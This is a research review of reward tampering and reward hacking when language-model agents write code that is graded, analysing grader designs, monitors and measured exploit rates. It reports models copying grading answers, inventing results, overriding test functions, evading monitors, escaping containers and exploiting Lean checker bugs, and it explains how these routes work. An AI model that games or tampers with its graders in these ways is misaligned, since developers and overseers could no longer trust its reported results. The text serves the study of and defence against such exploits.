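Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined how much MONA's results depend on the quality of the approval. In the data that the MONA team had released for the camera task, agents trained with ordinary learning blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of episodes. MONA agents never did, and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath then replaced the exact approval with simple classifiers trained on examples. The best agent trained this way also never hacked, but behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes.

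This result is weak evidence that MONA remains safe with imperfect approval. An agent that usually fails at the task may also fail at blocking the camera, as Heath acknowledges. The new agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, versus about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run.

#### The size of a step

MONA's protection also depends on what counts as one step. Blocking the camera and then pushing in two boxes takes many moves, so a one-step agent has no incentive to start. If a single action were "carry out this plan", the same hack would fit within one step and the theorem would not protect against it. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately.

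In the MONA paper's programming task, the model writes the whole program in a single step. It could write code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs without solving the problem, and MONA would not remove the incentive to do so.

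## Which assumptions fail when the agent writes the code being graded

Developers often train and test language-model agents on programming tasks because a computer can check the results. The agent gets a task and a machine to work on, then submits a new program or changes to an existing one. A grader tests the submission and turns the outcome into a reward. To do this, the grader usually has to run the agent's work, whereas a robot's reward function only has to observe the robot's work.

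### A grader with two inputs

Let x be the submission and e the state of the machine that runs it, including its files, installed programs and running processes. The observed reward is

verdict = G(x, e),

usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The intended reward R*(x) depends only on whether the submission does the task.

*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the agent must extend a small scripting language so that users can pick out letters of a text at regular intervals. After the change, `"abcdef"[::2]` should return `"ace"`. The tests run several such expressions and compare the results with the expected ones.

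If a submission does not do the task but the verdict is 1, there are three possible reasons:

- **The machine was already altered.** The agent may have worked on it earlier and changed the tests or a program that the tests use.
- **Running x altered the grading.** The machine started out in good order, but the submission changed the tests or their results while it was running.
- **x satisfies the tests without doing the task.** Nothing interfered with the grading, but the tests check too little.

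The first two are forms of tampering, either with the reward function or with its inputs. The third is gaming in the narrow sense. A designer could tell the three apart by repeating the grading under different conditions, resetting the machine to its starting state each time:

| Problem | Same submission, clean machine | Ordinary faulty submission, same machine | Same submission, outputs compared on another machine |
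|---|---|---|---|
| The machine was already altered | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Running x altered the grading | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| The tests check too little | Passes | Fails | Passes |

Every assumption in the table fails. A clean machine solves only the first problem, and comparing the outputs elsewhere solves the first two.

Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, give a more detailed formal model of grading. It divides a graded run into set-up, the agent's work, the handover, the computation of the outcome, the collection of the reward and the release of results. Six conditions govern these phases:

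1. The agent cannot see protected information, such as the expected answers.
2. The agent cannot control anything that belongs to the grader.
3. Only declared files pass from the agent to the grader.
4. The score comes from the grader's own output.
5. Crashes and time-outs count as failures.
6. No protected or leftover information reaches a later run.

Zheng and colleagues used a model checker, which explores every reachable state of a finite model, to check that safe configurations never violate these conditions, that an honest solution remains possible, and that unsafe configurations lead to violations. These checks validate the model but don't validate any particular benchmark.

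A seventh condition requires the accepted evidence to mean what the benchmark's designers intended. The model includes this condition but cannot enforce it, because rules about who may change which file do not determine whether the tests capture the task. Roughly, the first six conditions address tampering, and the seventh addresses tests that check too little.

### Why the verdict depends on what the agent can change

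In a causal diagram of code grading, three paths lead from the agent's actions A to the verdict:

- A → e → verdict
- A → x → e → verdict
- A → x → verdict

On the first path, the agent changes the machine while working. On the second, the submission changes the machine when the grader runs it. The designer wants the third path, on which a better program passes more tests, but a bad program can also pass this way if the tests are weak. A designer can try to cut the first two paths but has to keep the third, because without it the reward would not depend on the agent's work.

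The second path is easy to overlook because it begins after the agent has submitted its work. Houlamy and colleagues point out that the agent can continue to act through its code whenever the grader runs that code. According to their survey, most existing frameworks rely on results from an environment that the submitted code controls. Evaluation in these frameworks therefore depends on state that the agent can alter, even if the agent never touched the grader while it was working.

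Everitt et al. and Uesato et al. stated their assumptions for robots, gridworlds and simulated rooms. No published theorem establishes whether those assumptions hold for G(x, e), so the answer has to be inferred from their definitions. The papers on code grading describe how graders work but do not test the assumptions of the earlier proofs.

### Is the reward function private?

A test suite is private, in the everyday sense, if the agent can neither read nor edit it. Test suites often aren't private in this sense. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) studies agents that train machine-learning models, and in its least restrictive setting the agent can edit the script that computes its own score.

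Claims 2 and 3 of the 2021 tampering paper rest on a different assumption, that the reward function is "private", meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. An agent that reads its tests does not violate this assumption, and a current-reward-function agent needs access to its reward function to evaluate its plans. Editing the tests does not violate the assumption either, since the claims are about this kind of influence.

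Code grading violates the technical assumption in another way. The tests determine x's inputs, and its effects on the machine may depend on those inputs. For example, testing a clean-up tool makes it delete files. The reward function therefore changes the state of the machine without any further decision by the agent. This does little harm if the designer destroys the machine after grading and keeps only the verdict, because nothing else can then affect the agent's later rewards.

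Hiding the tests from the agent makes them a better measure of the task, a benefit that the tampering proofs do not cover. Suppose the tests for the scripting language contain 20 expressions. An agent that has seen them could submit a program that handles only those 20, which would earn an observed reward of 1 and an intended reward of 0. If the tests are hidden, the agent can pass reliably only by adding the feature.

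### Does the reward function depend on the policy?

If the designer writes the tests in advance and nothing can change them, the reward function is the same whatever the agent does, but an agent that writes the tests determines the reward function through its policy.

Suppose an agent's program passes thorough tests 60% of the time and trivial tests every time. If the agent writes the tests, it can expect a reward of 0.6 from thorough ones and 1 from trivial ones. Armstrong and colleagues would call this learning process riggable, because the agent can push it towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy. In the MONA programming experiment, the model given ordinary training learned to write trivial tests.

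Formal proofs do not remove the problem if the agent also decides what to prove. *SWE-Proof* (2026) is a benchmark in which language models repair software and supply machine-checked proofs. In its strict settings, a verifier checks the agent's implementation against the agent's own specification. Such a proof shows that the program meets the specification, but the agent could write a specification that is easy to meet, such as "the function returns some text."

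The benchmark therefore uses additional graders. One checks whether the formally verified implementation matches the agent's change to the actual software. Another searches for an input on which that change violates a formal standard fixed in advance. This makes the verdict depend on a standard that the agent did not write.

### Is a fresh machine a safe state?

In a safe state, all feedback is accurate. The obvious candidate in code grading is a fresh machine, e₀, which the agent has never used. But the grader usually has to run x to learn anything about it, and each run can change the machine:

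e₀ → run x on test 1 → e₁ → run x on test 2 → e₂ → … → verdict

The designer controls only the initial state e₀, and every later state may depend on what the submission x did. A fresh machine can grade a thousand ordinary submissions correctly and the next one incorrectly, so safety is a property of the pair (x, e).

Zheng and colleagues describe a case of this kind in Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs. The grader ran separately from the agent, accepted only permitted files, and rebuilt the whole project from scratch. But one of the submitted files switched off part of the proof check, so the agent received full reward for an invalid proof.

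Using a fresh machine for each test prevents one test from affecting another, but x is still present on each machine and can affect the test running there. Houlamy and colleagues found a task whose tests ran two parts of a program on the same machine, so running the first part could change the result for the second. With separate machines, both tests start from e₀.

A fresh machine can remain safe if the grader does not have to run the agent's code. In another task, the agent looks at a picture of a chessboard and writes the winning moves to a file, and the grader compares them with the correct moves. This works for answers, but most programming tasks ask for a program, and reading a program is a less reliable way to find out what it does than running it.

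### Does corruption depend on the observer?

The majority-vote theorem of Everitt and colleagues assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives feedback, not on what the feedback is about. In code grading, the observers are the machines that run the tests, and they observe the submission.

Suppose a submission does not do its task, so R*(x) = 0. Three machines run the same tests on it, and the designer assumes at most one is compromised, which appears to satisfy the condition for a majority vote.

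| What is wrong | G(x, e₁) | G(x, e₂) | G(x, e₃) | Majority | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The third machine is compromised | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The submission is misleading | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The vote among the three machines corrects for a compromised machine but not for a misleading submission, because all three receive the same submission. Even if every machine starts out uncompromised, a submission that alters the grading as it runs, or merely satisfies weak tests, will do so on all three.

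Giving each machine different tests can help, but a majority vote can still overrule the one correct verdict. If only the third set of tests exposes the fault, the verdicts are 1, 1 and 0, and the submission passes. The designer could instead require all three graders to pass the submission, which would catch the fault but reject more good submissions. If each grader independently rejects 5% of good submissions, a majority vote rejects about 0.7% of them, while the unanimous rule rejects about 14%. Under the unanimous rule, a single broken machine that always returned 0 would also block every submission. A majority vote therefore protects better against faulty machines, but unanimity is better at catching misleading submissions, provided that the graders check different things.

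### Is corruption independent of the query?

The proof for decoupled approval assumes that the agent's question cannot corrupt the feedback, though its action can. In code grading, asking about a submission means running it, so the question is itself an action and can corrupt the feedback too.

Suppose an agent samples two submissions independently. It uses the first in its project, sends the second, x′, to the grader, and learns only from the score of x′. Let b(x′) be the amount by which x′ inflates its own verdict. The expected policy-gradient update, apart from the learning rate, is then

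E[(R*(x′) + b(x′)) ∇log π(x′)] = ∇E[R*(x′)] + ∇E[b(x′)].

The inflation and the gradient now depend on the same sample, x′, so the corruption term no longer vanishes. It pushes the policy towards submissions that inflate their own verdicts. If honest submissions do the task 60% of the time and misleading ones always pass, misleading submissions score 0.4 higher on average, whatever the agent does with its first sample. Misleading submissions are an example of what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing actions, which their guarantee does not cover.

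The assumption is more plausible for a machine that was already altered. If the alteration makes every submission pass with the same score, the agent learns nothing from the scores, but it also doesn't learn to prefer bad submissions. Decoupling could therefore help if a submission damages a shared machine in a way that affects all later verdicts equally.

Uesato and colleagues also describe an impractical procedure that avoids the problem. The agent sends a human supervisor a description of each action, and the supervisor scores it before the agent carries it out. Even an action that would corrupt the feedback then receives an uncorrupted score. For code, a reviewer would score each submission before anyone runs it. The submission could no longer alter the grading by running, but the reviewer would have to work out what the program does by reading it, and the code might mislead them.

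### Scoring after execution

Current-reward-function optimization might seem to solve part of the problem, since an agent that judges its plans by the original tests gains nothing by replacing them. But standard training on graded code works differently:

1. The model produces a submission.
2. A machine runs the submission and the tests.
3. The grader records a score.
4. The learning algorithm makes well-scored behaviour more likely.

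*The Verification Horizon* (2026) explains that test-based rewards for software tasks typically evaluate only the final state of the code, by applying the model's changes and then running the tests. Any change to the tests or the machine before the score is recorded can therefore affect what the model learns.

Uesato and colleagues point out that current-reward-function optimization tries out plans only in simulation, where they cannot affect the real reward function. When an agent is trained on graded code, every trial runs on a real machine, and the score comes from whatever grading process exists when the trial ends.

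The difference matters for some plans but not for others. Suppose again that an honest attempt does the task 60% of the time:

| Plan | Score recorded after execution | Predicted result judged by the original tests | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt the task | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Replace the tests and submit an unfinished program | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Submit a program that satisfies only the tests | 1 | 1 | 0 |

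Standard training reinforces the second and third plans more than the first. Current-reward-function optimization would rule out the second plan but not the third, for the same reason that it does not stop an agent from showing fake diamonds to a camera.

Even the protection against the second plan depends on how the designer defines the reward function. If the function is "run these 20 tests", the agent gains nothing by replacing them, but if it is "run whatever tests are in this folder", the agent gets credit for replacing them even under the present function. The second definition violates the assumption of a state-based reward function, because the verdict on a program depends on which tests are in place when the grader runs.

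A language model may still refuse to replace its tests because it evaluates the plan against the user's request. But the training procedure doesn't guarantee this, and a procedure that rewards the replacement makes refusal less likely.

### What a separate grader restores

Careful engineering can prevent some of these failures. If the designer fixes the grader in advance and keeps it on a separate machine, the agent cannot change it. How far this restores the assumptions depends on exactly what the designer separates from the agent.

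*AutoformBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing advanced mathematics in Lean, separates the grader from the agent's workspace. After the agent finishes, the system creates a new workspace from a trusted copy and adds only the agent's submission file and submission folder. Changes the agent made anywhere else have no effect on the verdict, which cuts the path A → e → verdict. A checker then compares the submitted statements with trusted versions and verifies that the proofs use only permitted axioms, and a second, independent program rechecks the accepted proofs. These steps make it harder for a submission to pass by influencing a single checker.

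Houlamy and colleagues also separate running the code from judging the results. In their system, SplitBench, the machine that runs the submission receives the expression "abcdef"[::2] but not the expected answer "ace". It sends back whatever the submission returns, and a trusted component elsewhere compares this with the answer. A false report that all tests have passed has no effect, because the trusted component doesn't use such reports. (Many of the converted tasks make an exception for tests of features that already existed.) With this design, the verdict becomes

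verdict = J(y₁, …, yₙ),

where yᵢ is the output that comes back for input i and J is a fixed comparison. The submission may take over the machine that runs it, but it can affect the verdict only through the outputs.

Applied to these two arrangements, the earlier definitions give the following results:

| Assumption | Fixed tests on a fresh machine, which also decides the verdict | Fresh machine runs x, separate component judges the outputs |
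|---|---|---|
| The reward function does not depend on the policy | Holds until x runs | Holds |
| The reward function is private, in the technical sense | Holds if only the verdict outlasts the machine | Holds if only the outputs and verdict outlast the machine |
| A safe state exists | Holds until x runs | Holds for the comparison, but not for whether the tests capture the task |
| Corruption depends on the observer, not on the submission | Fails | Fails |
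| Corruption is the same for every query | Fails | Fails |

The last two assumptions still fail because the separate component does not improve the tests. It removes the errors that differ between machines, so the remaining errors depend only on the submission, and neither a majority vote nor decoupling can correct them. The verdict is now a fixed observed reward for each submission, as in the original corrupt-reward model. The designer cannot tell from the scores alone which passing submissions do the task, and needs some other reason to believe that the tests are accurate.

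Houlamy and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave the problem of weak tests to the people who write each task, because a grader that checks only results cannot distinguish an unintended shortcut from a proper solution. When they had an AI agent attack SplitBench, most of the successful attacks exploited weak tests in the original tasks, and none exploited a flaw in SplitBench itself. In a few cases, the outputs were right but the submission had not implemented what the task required.

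Even a correct result may not be enough to justify a reward, as an example from Zheng and colleagues shows. Agents had to work out which records in a telecom company's data belonged together. One agent wrote a program that inferred this from the records, while another downloaded the answers from the internet and converted them to the required format. Both received full reward. Rewarding the second agent is not an error if the designer only wants the finished file, but it is if the reward is meant to train or measure the ability to match records. Comparing the file with the right answers cannot reveal that error.

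A separate grader also does not stop the agent from getting information it should not have. Atinafu and Cohen treat changing the evaluation and reading held-out data as independent problems. In their tests with scripted attacks, neither protecting the evaluation code nor blocking access to the data prevented the other problem, so a designer needs both defences.

The assumptions that separation does restore can fail if the separation fails. SplitBench relies on the barriers between its machines, and Houlamy and colleagues acknowledge that a flaw in the underlying software could defeat all of them. They recount that in July 2026 agents at OpenAI used a publicly known flaw in Linux to act outside their container, the isolated environment meant to confine them. A submission could also attack the trusted component through its outputs, which that component has to read. SplitBench therefore limits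 the size and format of the outputs, but a review of one converted task still found a way for a submission to exhaust the memory of the machine that judged it.

Separation also works differently from current-reward-function optimization, under which the agent can change its reward function but doesn't benefit from doing so. A separate grader blocks tampering, but the agent would still benefit if it succeeded. If the barrier has a gap that submissions can exploit during training, the verdict will again depend on state the agent can alter, and standard training will reinforce the submissions that use the gap.

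## What protection survives in code grading, and what has been measured

Most of the assumptions behind the tampering proofs fail when a grader runs the agent's own code. Engineering can restore some of them. Designers mainly use five protections:

| Protection | What it restores | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| A grader the agent cannot edit | The reward function no longer depends on the agent's policy | Leaked answers, weak tests, and whatever the submission does while the grader runs it |
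| Re-running the submission on a clean machine | A safe state at the moment grading starts | Weak tests, and whatever the submission does once it runs |
| Hidden tests | None of the proofs' assumptions, but a pass becomes better evidence that the program does the task | Answers the agent can find elsewhere, and tests that check the wrong thing |
| Checks that read the submission without running it | A grading machine that the submission cannot alter by running | Code that misleads its reader |
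| A proof checker with a small trusted core | Accurate feedback on whether a proof establishes a formal statement | The statement itself, and bugs in the checker |

None of the five protections makes corruption independent of the submission or removes the agent's motive to bypass the protections, so how well they work has to be tested experimentally.

### Locking the grader and the data

Atinafu and Cohen gave agents three machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying small images and judging the sentiment of sentences. An agent could raise its score dishonestly by rewriting the script that computes it (evaluator tampering) or by training on the held-out test data (leakage). The experiment had four settings, which protected the evaluation, the data, both or neither.

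A scripted attacker tried both routes in 120 episodes per setting, with each of two language models:

| Setting | Tampering succeeded | Leakage succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 100% |
| Protected code computes the score | 0% | 100% |
| Training cannot read the test data | 100% | 0% |
| Both protections | 0% | 0% |

The results were the same for both models, TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B, as one would expect when a script carries out the attack.

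The models also worked on the tasks unscripted, with a prompt that asked them to improve the score and did not mention cheating. They tried to change the evaluation in half of the episodes, but their training code never read the held-out data. No attempt succeeded when protected code computed the score, because the system then ignores the agent's version of the evaluation script by design. This is evidence that the protection worked, but not that the agents would stop trying.

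The rate of one half is hard to interpret. It pools equal numbers of episodes from two agent designs, and Atinafu and Cohen do not report the designs separately, so one may have changed the script every time and the other never. They also count any change to the evaluation script as an attempt, whatever its purpose. Both models are small and old by the standards of 2026, so the rate may be quite different for current agents.

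Protecting the evaluation increased the median running time by 25–31%. In control episodes, where the agent changed nothing, both protections together added only about 2%. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to the extra evaluations that active agents trigger. The control episodes also produced no false alarms, although the reported score differed from the trusted one in 11 of the 240 unprotected episodes. A mismatch between the two scores is therefore weak evidence of cheating unless the logs also show a changed script or a forbidden read.

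### Combining defences

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on longer tasks, such as searching logs for the cause of a fault or making a program faster. Every task has an honest solution, but the environment also offers shortcuts. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log. It instead copied the answers from a folder of grading data that the instructions did not mention. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a predictor and report its accuracy. It read the checking script, found that the script never loaded the predictor, and submitted an empty file with invented figures.

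The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose later training was reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but was later trained mainly to imitate examples, had a rate of 0.6%. This suggests that reinforcement learning encourages exploits, but the two training procedures also differ in other ways.

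The baseline environment follows the common practice of storing grading scripts and related data near the agent's files. Thaman added four defences to it, first one at a time and then together.

| Defence | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Different file names or codes in each run | 5.2% |
| Recomputing or otherwise verifying each step | 4.4% |
| Removing grading data from the agent's reach | 4.1% |
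| Grader outside the sandbox, with protected files and strict parsing | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The best single defence failed to stop more than half of the exploits. The four defences' separate reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points, more than the original 6.5, so the defences must block some of the same exploits. The share of tasks solved barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the defences did not hinder honest work.

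All 13 models used exploits more often when Thaman made the honest solution harder and left the shortcuts unchanged. R1-Zero's rate rose to 22.3%, Sonnet 4.5's to 1.8% and Opus 4.5's to 1.2%. The last two increases are too small to be significant on their own, but the direction is the same in every model. This suggests that a model that never cheats on easy tasks may still cheat on harder ones.

These rates are lower bounds, because Thaman's rules can only flag exploits that leave a recognizable trace in the logs. Among models that show their reasoning, 72% of the runs with an exploit contained an explicit justification for it, so a monitor that searched the reasoning for such statements would also miss exploits, in the other 28% of those runs.

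### Hidden tests

Some of Thaman's tasks form chains, in which each step builds on the one before. Exploits became much more common in chains of five steps, and the fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the agent cannot see. Thaman attributes the increase to this hidden check, because an agent that can no longer verify its own work has more reason to take a shortcut. The fifth step may also be harder than the earlier ones, and each model attempted only five chains of each length.

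Hiding a grader also gives the agent an incentive to find out how it works. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

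An agent may not need to see the tests if it has memorized a solution. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects, and models do not see its tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model it examined could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for at least some problems. The tests for one problem required an `edit_only` parameter that the task did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled from the project's release notes that a later version had introduced the parameter.

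The agent's workspace can also contain solutions. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped a successor benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Copied solutions pass even when the grader is locked and the machine is clean.

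### Training against a grader with a gap

The experiments described so far measured the behavior of models that were already trained. Another experiment used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems with an exploitable grader. The grader called a function that contained the tests, and a submission could replace that function by defining another with the same name. The prompt named the function but didn't say that the model could replace it.

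Before training, the model exploited the gap or tried to in 0.09% of its responses. In every run without safeguards, it learned the exploit within about 80 to 100 training steps. On new problems, 79% of the trained model's responses passed only the tests it had written itself, and another 14% solved the problem but replaced the function anyway. A model trained without the gap almost never did either.

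A clean machine would not have helped, because each submission brought the replacement function with it. A separate component that compares outputs would have stopped this exploit. The researchers left the gap open and tried to discourage its use. A monitor flagged suspicious responses, and the training procedure either penalized these or removed them from the data. Each combination had three runs:

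| Monitor | Penalizing flagged responses | Removing flagged responses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct tests | Exploits in about 0% of responses | Exploits in 0.9% |
| Correct tests, with 10% of the labels flipped | 15% on average; one run learned the exploit | Less effective than penalties |
| Probe that reads the original model's activations | 0% | One run learned the exploit |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 reading the code | Still protective, but the model learned much less about programming | Two runs learned the exploit, and the model again learned less |

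The monitor in the first row can determine whether a program is correct, so a designer who had it could use it as the grader. Its success shows that the method can work and that the other monitors failed because of their errors.

Another approach, inoculation prompting, encourages the exploit in the training prompt and omits the encouragement after training, in the hope that the model will exploit the grader only when asked. Some models then rarely used the exploit, but others used it almost all the time.

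#### Why a 90% accurate monitor was not enough

The rewards explain one of the failures. A response earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for correct formatting, and the penalty was 3 points. An exploit that the monitor caught therefore earned 0.5, and one that it missed earned 3.5. With 90% of exploits caught, the average was

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

An honest but wrong answer earned only 0.5. The learning algorithm compares responses to the same problem, so it still favoured the exploit on problems the model could not solve.

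If the monitor catches a share d of exploits and the penalty is P, an exploit earns 3.5 − dP on average. This is less than the 0.5 earned by an honest failure only if dP is greater than 3. With a penalty of 3, even perfect detection only lowers the exploit's average reward to 0.5. A penalty of 4 is enough if the monitor catches more than 75% of exploits, but it also does more harm whenever the monitor flags an honest solution.

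#### Monitors that do not run the code

The last two monitors in the table judged a response without running it, but the response could still mislead them. Haiku recognized exploits with 67% accuracy on examples set aside before training, but with about 50% accuracy during training. It struggled with long responses and with comments that misdescribed the code. In one run, the model's responses became far longer than in other runs, and more exploits went undetected.

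In the runs where the model adopted the exploit, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from start to end. These runs were too few to show that the model had learned to evade the monitors, but the REALab agent trained against a tampering detector did learn to evade it.

### Proof checkers

A proof checker also judges a submission by reading it, but its rules are exact. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a finished proof. If the kernel is correct, no submission can make it accept a false theorem, however the agent came up with the proof. Unlike tests, a proof can cover all of a program's inputs.

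Lean's other parts are less secure. A submitted file can contain code that runs while Lean builds the proof, and this code may interfere with the checking. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore recommends stricter checks for proofs whose author may be malicious, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs. The strictest check works much like the one in *AutoformBench*. It keeps the intended theorem in a trusted file, and the designer can add a second, independent checker. A tool called comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox and replays it outside the sandbox.

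This arrangement restores a safe state for the narrow question of whether the proof establishes the formal theorem. It still depends on the sandbox, on comparator itself, and on no proof being able to fool all the checkers at once.

Two bugs that came to light in July 2026 show that even a small core can fail. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes the first, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. It let malicious code make the kernel accept any theorem, but it did not affect comparator. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), released six days later, describes the second, which could get a false theorem past the kernel even when the designer used comparator. The independent checker nanoda did not have this second bug but had a different one, and a single proof could exploit both. All three bugs have been fixed.

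Two checkers with different bugs are unlikely to accept the same faulty proof by accident. But an author who knows both bugs can write a faulty proof that both accept, so the errors still depend on the submission.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, report that at least three proofs claimed by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on a bug in the software around Lean's kernel. The bug let Lean report success without the kernel checking the theorem in the ordinary way. They expect provers trained by reinforcement learning to find any such loophole that increases their reward, though three proofs do not show how often this happens.

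### Proofs of the wrong statement

Even a perfect checker would accept a valid proof of a misstated theorem. Some misstatements come from Lean's conventions. Division by zero returns 0, and so does 2 − 3 in the natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook can mean something else in Lean.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five theorem-proving benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks flagged 4,833 possible faults. For 398 of these, a machine-checked certificate confirmed the fault, for example by giving a counterexample to the theorem or showing a contradiction among its assumptions. These counts are not error rates, because the versions overlap and many of the unconfirmed faults may be false alarms.

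Faults of this kind can make a problem easier or harder. The formal statement in an early version of one combinatorics problem assumed that no smaller number was a period of a certain sequence. Lean could refute this assumption at once, and anything follows from a contradiction, so a trivial proof was enough. Other faults make a theorem false, so it has no valid proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected some of the statements and found that the faults had raised some reported scores and lowered others.

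The risk is greater when a model translates the statement, which researchers call autoformalization. In a pilot study for *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026), 19% of a leading system's translations of graduate-level analysis differed in meaning from the original. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) gives an example of how a mistranslated statement can be proved. A sentence about the smallest number with some property presupposes that such a number exists. Lean's function for the smallest element returns 0 when no number qualifies, so a translation that uses this function can have a valid proof even if no one has shown that the number exists.

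The checker can even lead to mistranslation. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean step by step. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (about 19%), so it was less reliable for the steps where a grader most needs accuracy. In 12 cases, a student had made a small error, such as multiplying matrices whose sizes did not match. Lean rejected the faithful translation, and the system revised it until Lean accepted it, which corrected the student's mistake despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning.

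*AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) relies on similar instructions. Under its prompt, the model must not weaken a claim or choose definitions that make it trivially true, and should leave a faithful statement unproved if the proof is too hard. The kernel cannot enforce these instructions because it accepts any theorem with a valid proof, including a weakened one.

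A trusted file prevents the agent from choosing an easy statement, but it doesn't protect against the designer's mistakes in that statement.

### Faulty tests without tampering

Ordinary software tests have the same flaw, which OpenAI measured in two audits. The first covered 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious faults in the tests or the description. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the problem description, so valid solutions that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

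The faulty problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. The true share may be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. In that audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken (27% of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 to be broken (34%). *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on a separate audit of the full set, estimated that 15–24% of tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's figures also include tasks that were too easy to pass, so the two audits' estimates are closer than they look.

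Nobody tampered with any of these tests, so an incentive guarantee would not have prevented the false verdicts. A model trained on such tasks gets no reward for some correct solutions and has to learn to guess which solutions the tests accept.

Models pass some of the broken tasks. The supervised agents judged 200 tasks broken, about 30 of them mainly because their tests check too little. If no model could pass the other 170, the highest possible score would be about 77%, but the best score on the benchmark had reached 80.3%. A model may pass such a task by following the project's conventions, guessing well, or remembering the original solution.

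Weak tests are the fault that matters most for reward hacking, and the audits were less suited to finding them. The first audit covered only problems that a strong model often failed, so it excluded any whose tests were so weak that the model always passed. In the second audit, human reviewers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, more than twice the 4.1% that the supervised agents found. Neither the reviewers nor the agents examined the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.
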